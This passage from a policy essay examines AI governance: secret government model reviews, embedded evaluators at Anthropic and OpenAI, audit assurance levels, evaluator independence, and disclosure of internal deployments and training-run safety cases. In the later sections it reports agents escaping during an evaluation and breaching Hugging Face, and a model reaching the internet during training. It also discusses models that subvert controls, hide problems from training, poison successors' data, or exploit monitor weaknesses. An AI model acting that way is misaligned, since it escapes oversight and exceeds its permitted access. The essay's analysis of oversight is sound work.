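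Customers have even less standing. Legion LegalTech, which builds AI software for lawyers, filed a complaint against the United States on 23 June, and Protect Democracy cites that complaint in discussing the suspension. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), Legion's founder later supported Protect Democracy's request for the framework. The appeals process De Mooy wants would be for developers, so a firm whose product stopped working overnight would still depend on the developer to argue its case.

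The public's best official source on these reviews so far is an index of documents it isn't allowed to read. The government hasn't published how many models it has reviewed, how long the reviews took, or what it concluded. De Mooy argues that secrecy should protect technical findings and not "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". She also expects companies to advertise that they have completed the review. A bank might reasonably take this as a sign that a model is safe, but the review may have covered only cyberattacks, the threshold is secret, and completing the review may mean only that 30 days passed.

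### What secrecy protects

The government can still have good reasons for secrecy. A test of hacking ability is a collection of attacks, and a good one might exploit flaws that nobody has fixed. Publishing the test would reveal those flaws to attackers. Even the scores could help a foreign intelligence service decide which model is most worth stealing.

The stronger argument is that the decisive evidence may be classified. Suppose the NSA knows that a foreign government has broken into the control systems of several American water utilities, and lacks only a way to move from one part of each system to another. A model that did poorly on every public test but was good at that one task would be very dangerous. Neither the developer nor an outside evaluator could have known about the danger, and officials couldn't explain why they wanted to restrict the model without telling the intruders that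 the agency had noticed them. This is the best reason for giving a security agency a place in release decisions, and a rule requiring full public reasons for each restriction would defeat that purpose.

These arguments justify withholding the tests, the scores and sometimes the reasons in a particular case. They don't obviously justify withholding the seven-page framework. A framework that says how long a review lasts, which officials take part and how a company applies would be of little use to an attacker, and the government has already shown this one to several competing companies. If it contains operational details that need protection, such as where the government keeps the models, officials could redact those passages and release the rest, though they maintain that no part of the document can be released separately.

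Secrecy can also weaken security. Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know so little about. New and smaller developers would be most affected, and the government probably knows least about their models.

Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out bad motives. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. Three months later, another part of the government suspended Anthropic's models. It might have had compelling evidence about their cyber abilities, or it might have been continuing the quarrel. Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before, but the public record doesn't settle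 whether it did so here. A threshold published in May, before the suspension, would have helped the government if it was acting in good faith and embarrassed it if it was retaliating.

### Public thresholds and secret methods

De Mooy proposes a middle way based on export controls. For decades, American rules on encryption and computing hardware have included public technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip. A company could check its product against the limit and work out its obligations, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. For AI, officials could publish the threshold that triggers a review and keep the tests secret.

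The simplest public threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training, perhaps the 10²⁶ operations that California and New York use. A developer knows this amount before training starts. But De Mooy concedes that it is a poor measure of danger, because developers can stay just under the threshold, get more ability from the same computing power, or add dangerous abilities after the main training with little extra computing power. If developers became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 3²). The government would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would then cover more and more harmless models.

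It could instead describe the dangerous abilities in words. Developers already do this, and OpenAI published its definition of Critical cyber capability without any apparent harm, so it is hard to argue that a similar definition from the NSA would endanger the country. But words like OpenAI's "many" hardened systems leave a lot to the judgment of whoever runs the test. Using both kinds of threshold would probably work best, with computing power as a rough first screen and the described abilities to show what reviewers are looking for.

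A more serious limit of the comparison with encryption is that a published AI threshold would settle only which models have to take the secret test, whereas a published key length settled much of what a company had to do. A developer could predict that the government would review its model, but not whether the model would pass or, if it failed, why. So the middle way largely answers De Mooy's first question, but does very little for appeals, customers or the public. It is still worth adopting, because it has almost no downside and smaller developers would know whether to come forward.

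The secret part would need a second reader with a security clearance. The Federation of American Scientists suggests federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. The centres would check the evaluation standards, and the agencies would keep the final decision. This would catch technical errors but be less effective against political pressure, because the Defense Department would choose the centres, and both the centres and the NSA depend on that department. A congressional committee or an inspector general would be less expert and further from the decision, but freer to object.

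A judge is a suitable reader for the framework itself, and the Freedom of Information Act already allows judges to examine withheld records in private. The court in Protect Democracy's case could therefore read the seven pages and decide how much of them the government needs to keep secret.

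## What independent evaluators and auditors can examine

Independent evaluators and auditors read a developer's confidential material, test its unreleased models, and publish their conclusions. This gives the public some benefit from documents it can't see, much as a judge does by reviewing withheld records in private and then publishing a ruling. But unlike a judge, who can order the government to produce a document, an evaluator usually sees only what the developer has agreed to show. The value of the evaluator's conclusions therefore depends heavily on the terms of that agreement.

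### Testing a model, auditing a company, examining a decision

Suppose a developer's framework requires an extra biological filter on any model that scores above 50 on a certain test. The developer reports a score of 48 and releases the model without the filter. An evaluator who tests the finished model can check whether 48 is about right. An auditor can check whether the developer followed its framework, and on paper it did. Someone who examined the decision itself might learn that staff ran the test four times, scored above 50 on three runs, and reported only the fourth.

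If the model's real ability is exactly at the threshold, each run is equally likely to score below 50 or above it. The chance that at least one of four runs scores below 50 is then 94% (1 − 0.5⁴), so a company that wanted a passing score could nearly always get one. The tester would find nothing clearly wrong with a score of 48, and an auditor who saw only that score would have no reason to object.

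Until recently, developers mostly brought in outsiders to test models and find gaps in their safeguards, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For example, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before deployment and published a summary in September 2026. Testers need access to the model but very little access to the company. However, a test covers only the situations the testers thought of. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex, because several agents working together introduce many more sources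 of variation. Someone at the developer still has to decide how far to trust the results, and testers normally don't see how that judgement is made.

An audit compares what a company does with what it promised or with an outside standard. Auditors need records and interviews as well as access to the model. They also need promises specific enough to tell whether the company broke them, and the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contain few such promises.

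To examine a decision, evaluators and auditors need to follow the reasoning from the evidence to the outcome. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, including how the developer responded to warning signs. A finished model may look safe because its developer fixed a problem or because the model learned to hide it during training, and records of the run are better evidence of which happened than another test would be.

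METR has done related work on Anthropic's risk reports, judging whether the company's argument holds up. For the February 2026 report, METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated research. One covered the text METR first received, and the other accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR asked readers to rely on the first. Publishing both was a good choice because a review of only the corrected text would have credited Anthropic with an argument it hadn't originally made.

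### The AI Assurance Levels, one to four

Readers told that independent experts reviewed a model can't tell whether those experts had a login for two days or worked in the developer's offices for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust and need more access. Depending on the level and scope, that could include access to the model's internals, its training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records, and interviews with staff.

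**AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Access to the model and the company's own documents about it would probably be enough for an audit at this level. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI. Its weakness is that auditors may not notice what they haven't received. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Less experienced investigators might have missed the gaps.

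AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. Auditors get more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risk across the company as well as in one system. Governance records and staff interviews would matter much more at this level, because auditors can't learn from a model's test scores who can overrule the head of safety.

**AAL-3** would require auditors to make even fewer assumptions across all the relevant systems, processes and risks. They would presumably need to collect much of the evidence themselves, for example by drawing their own sample from the company's logs. Brundage and colleagues consider this level neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet.

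**AAL-4** is also out of reach for now. At this level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. They would have to know that the model they tested is the one the company runs, that the logs are complete, and that the company isn't training another model on undisclosed computers. This is probably one reason the allocation of computing power is on the list of things to inspect.

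Every audit that is feasible today assumes some honesty from the company. That assumption is reasonable for catching mistakes and wishful thinking, which are probably more common than fraud. It would be a poor basis for a treaty between rival governments, because each would want to know that the other's companies weren't lying.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire. An audit would list the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings would lapse if a key condition stopped holding, for example because the company had changed the model. This would prevent a developer from advertising an audit of a system it had since replaced. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

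Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a professional interest in more evaluation. They are also among the few people who know from experience what developers tend to withhold. Brundage and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

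In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies as embedded evaluators. Anthropic has since set up three levels of access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, SecureBio is at the first level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and six METR researchers are at the third. OpenAI had already run a pilot with METR and Redwood that summer, and on 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a research nonprofit) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models).

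The table compares the terms that the organisations announced or journalists reported.

| Arrangement | People and duration | Access | Who pays | Who may cut text | May the evaluator disclose a cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, level one (SecureBio) | Not reported | Narrow investigations, such as one chapter of a risk report | Not reported | Anthropic, which must approve publication | Not reported |
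| Anthropic, level two | Not reported | More information than at level one | Not reported | Anthropic may redact, but has no right of approval | Yes, and may challenge it publicly |
| Anthropic, level three (METR) | Six people; no end date reported | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | METR | Anthropic, within narrow categories | Yes, and may challenge it publicly |
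| OpenAI pilot (METR and Redwood) | One person from each, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | METR takes no payment; Redwood's terms not reported | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Code, data, training results and unfinished models, for agreed claims only; staff whom OpenAI selects | Not reported | OpenAI | Yes, and may explain its effect |
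| OpenAI, METR | Not reported | Unfinished models, training and test records, and monitoring records from one large training run | METR takes no payment | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Not reported | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approved in advance | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Not reported | Model internals, including during training runs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

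Where the table has no specific term for OpenAI's evaluators, the company's general policy gives some guidance. OpenAI told Reuters that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

The agreements differ in breadth as much as in depth. Apollo gets closer to OpenAI's training process than most outsiders have ever been to any developer's. It can send questions to unfinished versions of a model and look at the reasoning and rewards recorded during training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But it can use this access only to assess four claims:

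- training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's controls
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- the model has not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

If Apollo came across a sign that the model was dangerously good at biology, it would fall outside all four. METR's position at OpenAI is similar. thezvi quotes OpenAI as writing that METR would set its own priorities "within the selected run", which is OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement for a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

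METR's arrangement at Anthropic is much broader and probably the closest to AAL-2. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An evaluator who can hear about problems informally and then investigate them may find things that nobody thought to put in an agreement.

### Whether evaluators can read the decision record

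No reported term of these agreements gives an evaluator an explicit right to read the decision record of a release.

METR's six researchers at Anthropic come closest to seeing these criteria. If Anthropic's own risk assessors can read the memo that recommended a release, METR's researchers presumably can too. But the leaders who made the final decision may have kept their reasons where even the risk assessors can't see them. METR's access also excludes legally privileged information. Companies often ask lawyers to review risky decisions, and that advice is normally confidential. If a lawyer wrote the memo that weighed the danger of a release against the danger of a lawsuit, Anthropic could withhold the most revealing document in the file without breaking its agreement with METR. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. It could remove the doubt by keeping the safety reasons for each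 release in a separate document that contains no legal advice.

Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, may get something similar. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators could "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Following a decision might mean reading the minutes, attending the meeting or learning the outcome afterwards. Anthropic was still working out the details when it wrote this in September. By mid-October, it described its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access.

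OpenAI's new agreements mostly concern how models behave and how well monitors catch misbehavior. Apollo will see records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which are part of the decision record for a training run. None of its four claims requires it to see why the Safety Advisory Group recommended a release or whether any member disagreed. In the summer pilot, the two researchers studied OpenAI's internal monitoring, so they had no obvious reason to ask about release decisions.

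I think the largest gap in the new arrangements is that evaluators don't see the decision record, which is much shorter than the code and data they already handle. A developer that trusts six outsiders with its unfinished models could also show them the memo recording its approval of the last release.

### Who controls the report

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

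Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it would comment on and approve reports from new evaluators until they had a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of any report. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed, and the terms it announced for METR a week later are considerably better than those Reuters had described.

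Anthropic's wish to approve the work of new evaluators is understandable, since a newcomer may misread an internal test or fail to recognise a trade secret. But the public can't tell whether an approved report had its worst findings removed. In every assessment, SecureBio follows its own independence rules, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Those rules do little for readers if Anthropic refuses permission to publish.

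The summer pilot at OpenAI shows how little can reach the public even when evaluators have good access. OpenAI received METR and Redwood's 61-page report in full. According to Reuters, the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it. They could not independently disclose those redactions, although OpenAI's stated standard practice allows evaluators to disclose major ones. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the premises. A report about the weak points of a monitoring system needs some secrecy, so the public summary inevitably left out a lot. The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to defend, because telling readers that OpenAI had cut a paragraph would not have helped an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

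Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule: Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down their work, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and makes refusing somewhat embarrassing, but it also prevents the best-informed employees from contributing to the public report unless OpenAI cooperates or Apollo can find independent evidence for what they say.

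Developers worry mainly that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. One of Reuters' sources described two precautions under discussion: company staff would watch the embedded teams at work, and evaluators at one developer could not work at another at the same time. Having staff watch conflicts with METR's own proposal that developers allow private interviews with staff, and an engineer with doubts about a release is unlikely to raise them while being watched. The ban on working at two developers would do little harm if it applied to individuals, but considerable harm if it applied to organisations, because METR works with both companies and is one of the few bodies able to compare them.

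The worry has some basis. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents at the organisation earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Company-issued laptops and a ban on taking files home, as in the pilot, would address most of this risk without limiting the evaluators' freedom to publish.

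### Payment and Accenture's other business

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy, so a partner at the firm might soften a report's wording even if no one behaves corruptly. Anthropic concedes part of this point. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, it justified the payments by the importance and urgency of the work, but wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

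Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. METR, which describes its plans as ambitious, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Donors might take a long time to fund evaluation on Accenture's scale. If every large developer paid into a pool and an outside body chose the evaluators, developers would still fund the work, but evaluators would lose most of their dependence on them.

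METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still questions its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is so small that a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation, which is more realistic but doesn't deal with friendships or shared beliefs.

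Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a more serious problem than its fee. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell services built around Claude, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model (Anthropic, 2025). If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe to deploy, Accenture's salespeople would have to explain this to their clients. Accenture would therefore have a reason to hope for a good result even without pressure from Anthropic.

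On the day Anthropic announced Faculty's role, more than 100 researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, and more than 200 eventually signed it. They asked for a ban only on payment that depends on the findings, not on all payment by the company under evaluation. But they wrote that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Anthropic's payments to Accenture could meet the first condition, but the joint business group seems to breach the second, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* suggests.

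Anthropic argues that Accenture knows how companies use AI and will be one of several evaluators. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Faculty could do good technical work, but it would be better suited to testing models for Anthropic's own benefit, where a conflict of interest does less harm, than to vouching for the company in public.

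Goodfire's independence is also in question, though less seriously. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. There is nothing wrong with that as long as nobody counts it as an independent check.

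Evaluators may depend on developers more for access than for money. Donations can replace a developer's fee, but an evaluator that the developer never invites back still has very little to evaluate. METR and Redwood were unusually frank about this after the Hugging Face investigation. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They had also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. This dependence matters even if neither organisation had a bad motive.

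### Six people inside a large company

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objects to METR's arrangement with Anthropic because "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unread.

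METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. Six people who each work 48 weeks a year have 288 person-weeks, enough for about ten such studies if they do nothing else. Anthropic surely makes more than ten decisions a year that deserve this kind of attention.

Evaluators can be useful by examining only a sample of a developer's decisions. Suppose a developer makes 40 important safety decisions in a year and METR examines ten of them at random. If one of the 40 was handled badly, METR has a 25% chance of picking it, and if four were handled badly, it has about a 70% chance of picking at least one. Staff who don't know which decisions METR will examine also have a reason to handle all 40 properly. This works only if the evaluators choose what to examine and can recognise a bad decision. Krell is right that six people can't certify that a company is safe, and METR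 hasn't claimed that they can. It says its report will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of the work.

Random checks are less useful when the developer chooses what can be checked. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI only within one training run, so it would not find a problem in any other run, however many people it sent.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators by committing OpenAI to the same. He described their access as "employee-like". Critics of the November agreements think OpenAI has not delivered this.

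Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, so an employee who isn't on the approved list could not discuss a concern with them without the company knowing first.

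OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones. METR had written that outside researchers would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI has a fair reply to some of this. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. The company points out that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally. It also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because the data might look bad. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious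 first step towards broader rights.

"Employee-like" is vague because a developer's employees don't all have the same access. Many probably can't see the model's architecture, and METR can't see it at Anthropic either. But hardly any employee needs permission to talk to a colleague. On that point, OpenAI's terms for Apollo don't meet Altman's pledge on any ordinary reading, while Anthropic's terms for METR come reasonably close. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary agreements but concludes that they fall short. He also noticed that OpenAI linked them to its White House Accord commitments without mentioning Altman's pledge, which had gone much further.

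### What the White House Accord and Illinois' SB 315 add

Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September 2026. In one of its four measures, the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding".

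The Accord extends the promise of outside review beyond Anthropic and OpenAI to four companies that had said much less about it. It also covers safety practices, which is broader than testing a model. But it doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so each company can set its own terms for access, payment and publication. A company that hired a consultancy for two weeks, showed it a few documents and kept the report private would apparently meet its commitment. OpenAI's November agreements are far better than that. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents them as support for its commitments under the Accord.

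State laws can bind companies in a way that voluntary pledges can't, because breaking a law has legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, though it doesn't require them to hire any. According to AEI, SB 315 extends legal duties on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting to Illinois. These duties let an auditor compare a company's conduct with a framework that the company had to write.

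A legal duty to undergo an audit would add the most if it also settled the questions that Anthropic and OpenAI now settle by contract. Who chooses the auditor matters more than the required number of audits, because a company that can choose its auditor can also replace one who finds too much. The FRONTIER Act proposed in Congress would use licensed verifiers. It also matters who receives the full report. Brundage and colleagues would send the uncut version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, and give the public a summary. In the OpenAI pilot, a regulator with a right to the 61 pages could have compared them with the published summary and judged whether OpenAI had a good reason for each cut.

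## Decisions to train a model or use it internally

A developer has to publish a transparency report under California law, or send a model report to the European AI Office, only for a model it offers to others. If OpenAI's staff used GPT-6.1 Astra for a year and the company never released it, OpenAI would not have to produce either document.

### Harm before any release

A model used internally can cause harm that a later report can't undo. Thieves could steal its weights, or the model could misuse its access to the company's systems. It could also damage later models, because developers now use models to write training code and produce training data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that a model with the wrong goals could manipulate safety research or poison the next model's training data. The next model's system card might not mention the tampering,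 because the company might not know about it.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation, so a report due at release would have come too late to warn anyone. When OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert at the point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

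Thirty hours is too short for a regulator to read a filing and intervene. But with earlier disclosure, an outsider could have asked the company before the test how quickly it would notice an escape.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute also describes risks as now emerging earlier, "during AI development itself". It wants to help the industry develop better practices but isn't trying to make them mandatory.

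### What companies could disclose about internal use

The April 2026 paper on internal deployments, by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues, covers models that do "privileged tasks" inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining core infrastructure. It includes models that customers can also use, which is sensible because a model on public sale can still introduce a flaw into its successor's training code. Charnock and colleagues sort the disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

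One item under capabilities is the share of the company's internal computing power for running models that is used by models doing privileged tasks. Running a model with more computing power can make it far more capable than its training alone would suggest, and a rising share is a sign that the company is automating its research. But the figure also reveals the company's strategy, and a rival that sees a sharp rise may automate faster in response. The exact figure therefore belongs in a private report. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a normalised version. An index that started at 100 would hide the number of chips, but a jump to 300 would still alarm a rival, so companies should probably delay publishing even the index.

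Under usage, a company would disclose what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how. Outsiders could then judge how much damage a faulty model could do before anyone noticed. If models propose 10,000 changes in a month and people review 98% of them, 200 still go in without review. How people review the changes matters too, since an engineer who approves 400 a day may not be reading them. The percentage seems safe to publish, although it could attract criticism or reveal how the company organises its work. A list of the parts of the pipeline that get the least review should stay private, because it would show an attacker where to hide something.

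Stress tests of the monitoring system are a good example of a safety mitigation to disclose, because outsiders who know how a company tests its monitors can often find weaknesses it missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Attackers could use the results if they were published. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could too, which is a realistic worry if published text ends up in training data. The detailed results therefore belong in a private report. The public version could state that outsiders tested the monitors and whether the company fixed what they found.

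The governance category includes a list of uses that the company prohibits, such as letting a model change its own weights or use a cluster of chips unsupervised. The list shows whether the company has thought about these dangers, and it is the easiest of the four items to publish. Publishing it could embarrass a company whose list is short, but it could also give a careful company an excuse to relax if a competitor's list is shorter. Anthropic has already published a comparable detail. It allowed 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before using the model widely inside the company, and readers can reasonably question whether that was long enough.

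Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. They prefer a separate report to a chapter in a system card, because a chapter would probably cover only the work that contributed to the released model. They also like another group's proposal to define a significant change as anything that invalidates the company's last published safety case. If little had changed, the new report could mostly reaffirm the old one. But the company itself would decide whether its safety case still held, and it would have an incentive to decide that it did.

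Nobody can check such a report without access to the company. The paper argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks leave a record. That is optimistic, since a confidential report leaves a record only for the official who receives it. More persuasively, the paper notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks. An evaluator with inside access to four companies is much more likely to notice when one of them omits something.

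### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". The framework must also explain how the developer manages the risk that a model used internally will get around its controls. The developer largely decides how many staff or tasks make a use extensive.

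The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. New York will require confidential quarterly summaries from 2027. As Charnock and colleagues point out, SB 53 doesn't specify what a company should report about the internal use itself. A company could apparently conclude that the risk is low without giving the share of training changes that people review. California could adopt the paper's list as a template, which would also let officials compare companies.

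Three months between summaries is a long time at the current pace. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after Astra. Staff could therefore start using a model just after one summary, and customers could have it before the next.

OpenAI's documents show how narrowly a company can define which of its internal uses SB 53 covers. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law. The framework's risk process applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, for the risk that they circumvent oversight. OpenAI keeps its better-known Preparedness Framework separate, partly for practices that go beyond the law. That framework contains the rule that a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, so California may have no power to enforce the rule.

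The European Union comes closer to requiring notice of a training run. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies plan large runs well ahead, so they usually know this before training starts. But the notice is about the model's size, and the company doesn't have to include an explanation of why the training is safe.

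After that, the AI Office may hear little about the model until it reaches the market, since a Commission official has said that the rules won't apply during testing. The model report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but by then the information is mostly useful for understanding what has already happened.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

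OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI wants these documents to become safety cases eventually, but concedes that they won't soon be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal use or release.

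卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI should review the case for a training run. The case has to explain how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and sets out both in a "dissent report", to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. If a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw undermines the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that relied on it.

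The dissent report would be a big improvement on the decision records outsiders have seen so far, because it would put the strongest objection to a training run and the reply in writing before leaders decided.

The guidelines would give OpenAI's internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, access to the safety cases, and would give auditors enough access to check them. They don't specify whether the auditors would come from outside the company. The public would get the findings of investigations into serious incidents, but neither the public nor any regulator would get the safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, adds that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before release. It says the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, under the board committee's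 oversight.

The embedded evaluators are the most likely outside readers. OpenAI describes their work on training and internal use as "complementing our safety cases", in a passage that thezvi quotes. That could mean they read the cases and test their claims, or do separate work on similar questions. OpenAI could settle this by giving METR the safety case, the dissent report and the reply for the run METR is already studying.

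A regulator should probably receive the documents too. A training run can last for weeks, so a regulator who received them on the first day could still ask useful questions without delaying the start.

Federal agencies have recommended similar assessments without asking to see them. On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents, according to the National Law Review. Under the practices, companies should assess the risks before they start a run and begin only when their leaders are satisfied. The agencies also invite voluntary reports of incidents and near misses in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction. In September, one of OpenAI's models reached the live internet during training, and a person began reviewing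 the alert within about 18 minutes. That seems to qualify for a voluntary report, although it probably falls outside the state laws' definitions of an incident. Reports of near misses could teach officials a lot about training, since near misses should be more common than disasters.

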